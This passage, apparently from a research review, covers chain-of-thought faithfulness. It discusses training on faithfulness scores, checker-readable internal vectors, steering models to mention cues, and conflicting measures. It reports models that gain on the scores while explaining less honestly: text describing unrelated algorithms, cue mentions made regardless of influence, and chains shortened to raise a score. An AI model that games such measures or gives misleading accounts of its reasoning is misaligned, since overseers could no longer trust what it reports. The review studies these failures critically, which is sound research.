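| Dots | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
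| Mistake | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | −1.9 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Forgetting | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 4.8 |

On the forgetting measure, training with dots gained 83% as much as direct training, but training with mistakes gained only 21% as much. Across OpenBookQA and LogiQA, a set of logic questions, training on one contextual measure raised another in 96 of 144 cases. Training with mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers suggest that these two measures conflict because the mistakes measure rewards answers that change when the reasoning is changed, while the paraphrase measure rewards answers that stay the same.

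The paper recommends the parametric measure as the more reliable training target. Training on it raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases, while training on contextual measures raised the parametric score in 40 of 48. But the first count leaves out one model's results on LogiQA, where four of the five contextual scores fell, although the second count includes the same model and kind of training. Including the omitted results makes the first count 48 of 60, or 80%, compared with 83% for the second, so the evidence that one direction is more consistent is weak.

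Some of the improved chains of thought contain false reasoning. One question was which wheel would stop a car quicker. Before training, the model argued for dry brake pads and then chose the option with wet ones. After training, it wrote that water increases friction "because water acts as a bonding agent" and chose the same wrong option. Its score on the test that cuts the chain short rose from 0.19 to 0.92. A faithful account of bad reasoning would contain such errors, so the higher score may reflect a real gain in faithfulness. But the model may instead have learned to write a better defence of an answer it would have given anyway.

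The researchers then took two versions of a Llama model, one trained on cutting the chain short and the other on dots, and combined them by adding together the changes to their weights. The combination scored 0.376 when the chain was cut short, compared with 0.121 for the original model and at most 0.167 for either version alone. But its paraphrase score moved further from the ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040, which a developer who checked only the first score would have missed.

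### Making a checker's result readable

Programs can check some statements about code or proofs without relying on human judgement. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, used such programs to train models that write an explanation followed by structured claims. For a piece of code, the claims include the type of algorithm and how its running time grows with the input. A small classifier receives the average of the model's internal vectors over the words of the explanation and has to predict the checker's result. Leaving out a term for the structured claims, the training loss is

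L = L_text + λ × L_checker

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, L_checker is the classifier's loss, and λ sets the balance between them.

With this training, the classifier predicted 98.6% of the results for 12 kinds of claim about code, compared with 28.6% without it. But the explanations described unrelated algorithms. For a program that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest remaining element, the model made correct structured claims but wrote in its explanation that the code "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In a rerun, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of the cases reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

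A vector can contain information that its word does not express. When the model writes "sum", attention can add information about the sorting code to the vector at that position. The classifier can use that information, but a reader sees only the word "sum". L_checker rewards the network for storing the result in the vectors, whether or not the sentence is true. Ananthula and Kumarappan found that neither raising λ from 1 to 10,000 nor starting from a pretrained model improved the explanations.

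Information that a classifier can read may also affect the output. In a simpler artificial task, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the vectors of one explanation with those of another. After the checker training, the model's claim changed to match the new vectors in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without it. So the vectors can influence a claim, but this does not show that the written words describe that influence.

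Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge an important limitation of the code result. They deliberately paired each program in the training data with an explanation of a different one, so L_text taught the model to write unrelated explanations. The experiment shows that readable vectors and false text can occur together, but not how often they would after training on accurate explanations. They propose rewarding the text itself when it passes the check. This should make explanations more accurate about the code, but a correct description of the code can still be wrong about how the model arrived at its answer.

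### Steering a model to mention a cue

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used it to make models mention cues that suggested a wrong answer. Their basic method averages the internal vectors from chains of thought that mention the cue, subtracts the average from those that don't, and uses the difference v while the model writes:

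h′ = h + α × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the vector at one layer for each new token, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and α, usually 5, sets the strength.

Steering worked reliably only for the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B. When the cue quoted a Stanford professor, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. The gain averaged 7 points across four cues on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These gains are net of answers that stopped mentioning the cue. With the professor cue on GPQA, 22% of the chains of thought began to mention the cue and 16% stopped.

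The next table shows the results for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU. The last row follows from the other three.

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested answer | 32% | 35% |
| Mentioned the cue | 62% | 89% |
| Did not mention the cue, among answers that followed it | 31% | 5% |
| Mentioned the cue, among answers that did not follow it | 59% | 86% |

After steering, the model chose the suggested answer about as often as before, so steering does not seem to have made the cue more persuasive. Hidden use of the cue nearly disappeared, which would help someone monitoring the model. But mentions of the cue rose by about as much among answers that did not follow it (59% to 86%) as among those that did (69% to 95%). The model seems to have learned to mention the cue whether or not it had influenced the answer.

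Where steering worked, its effect carried over well to new settings. A vector built from one cue worked about as well for another on GPQA, and vectors built from one dataset transferred to others. The size of the effect depended mainly on where the vector was applied rather than where it came from. A vector whose target text named no specific cue had a similar effect. But Nguyen and colleagues varied the cue only on GPQA and compared datasets only with the professor cue. They also used a single language model to judge every mention and did not compare its judgments with human labels.

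Steering also reduced accuracy on MMLU, by up to 7 points for Gemma-3 12B, and made slightly more of the chains of thought repetitive or incoherent.

### When measures conflict

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, from August 2026, compares two measures on explanations that models wrote themselves. The first averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model derives from it;
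- whether rewriting it to support another answer changes the prediction;
- whether the model notices that information is missing after the removal of key words from the input.

The second measure is the test in which the model edits its own explanation. The explanation passes if the answer then changes as intended. The two measures gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

Part of this conflict comes from the cut-off, because the researchers counted only the top quarter of explanations on the first measure as faithful, whereas any number can pass the second. If 60% passed the second, at least 35% of the verdicts would conflict even if both measures ranked the explanations in the same order. The conflict rate therefore does not show how far the underlying scores disagree.

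The choice of measure had practical consequences. The study put six solved examples with explanations into each prompt and measured the accuracy of the answers. Choosing the most faithful of the models' own explanations, by either measure, raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average compared with choosing at random. On school mathematics problems, choosing by the second measure raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 37 points but lowered Mistral-7B's by 41. On a sarcasm test, the explanations that scored lowest on that measure raised accuracy by 11 points, compared with 4 for those that scored highest.

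Explanations from other sources often worked better. On the sarcasm test, average accuracy was 56% with models' own explanations and 80% or 81% with explanations from two OpenAI models. On e-SNLI, human explanations did best at 72.6%, only slightly better than examples without explanations at 72.4%. These figures measure usefulness, which does not require faithfulness. The examples were questions the model had originally got wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers. These explanations can teach the model something, but they cannot describe how it reached its original answers.

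Two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because one may test dependence on the reasoning as a whole and the other dependence on a single step. Suppose a model gives two reasons for an answer, relies on both, and would keep the answer if it had only one. Replacing the whole chain of thought with dots might lower the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.30, a score of 0.60. Adding a mistake to one reason might lower the probability only to 0.85, a score of 0.05.

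Training on the second score would reward the model for leaving out one of the two reasons, because the remaining reason would then matter more to the answer. The score would rise while the explanation became less complete. FaithMATE produced a similar result. Among the chains of thought whose scores had improved most, the researchers found eight in which only the mistake score had risen sharply. Training had mainly shortened these chains, from an average of 899 characters to 730. The researchers judged the lost text redundant, and all eight answers stayed correct, but the mistake score does not measure whether the lost text was a repeated sentence or a second reason.

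A developer who trains on one measure needs to test the result with another that checks a different property. Truncating a chain of thought and replacing it with dots are too similar, because both remove text and check the same probability. A model that has learned to rely on its written reasoning for its answer will improve on both, but that would not show whether the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer.
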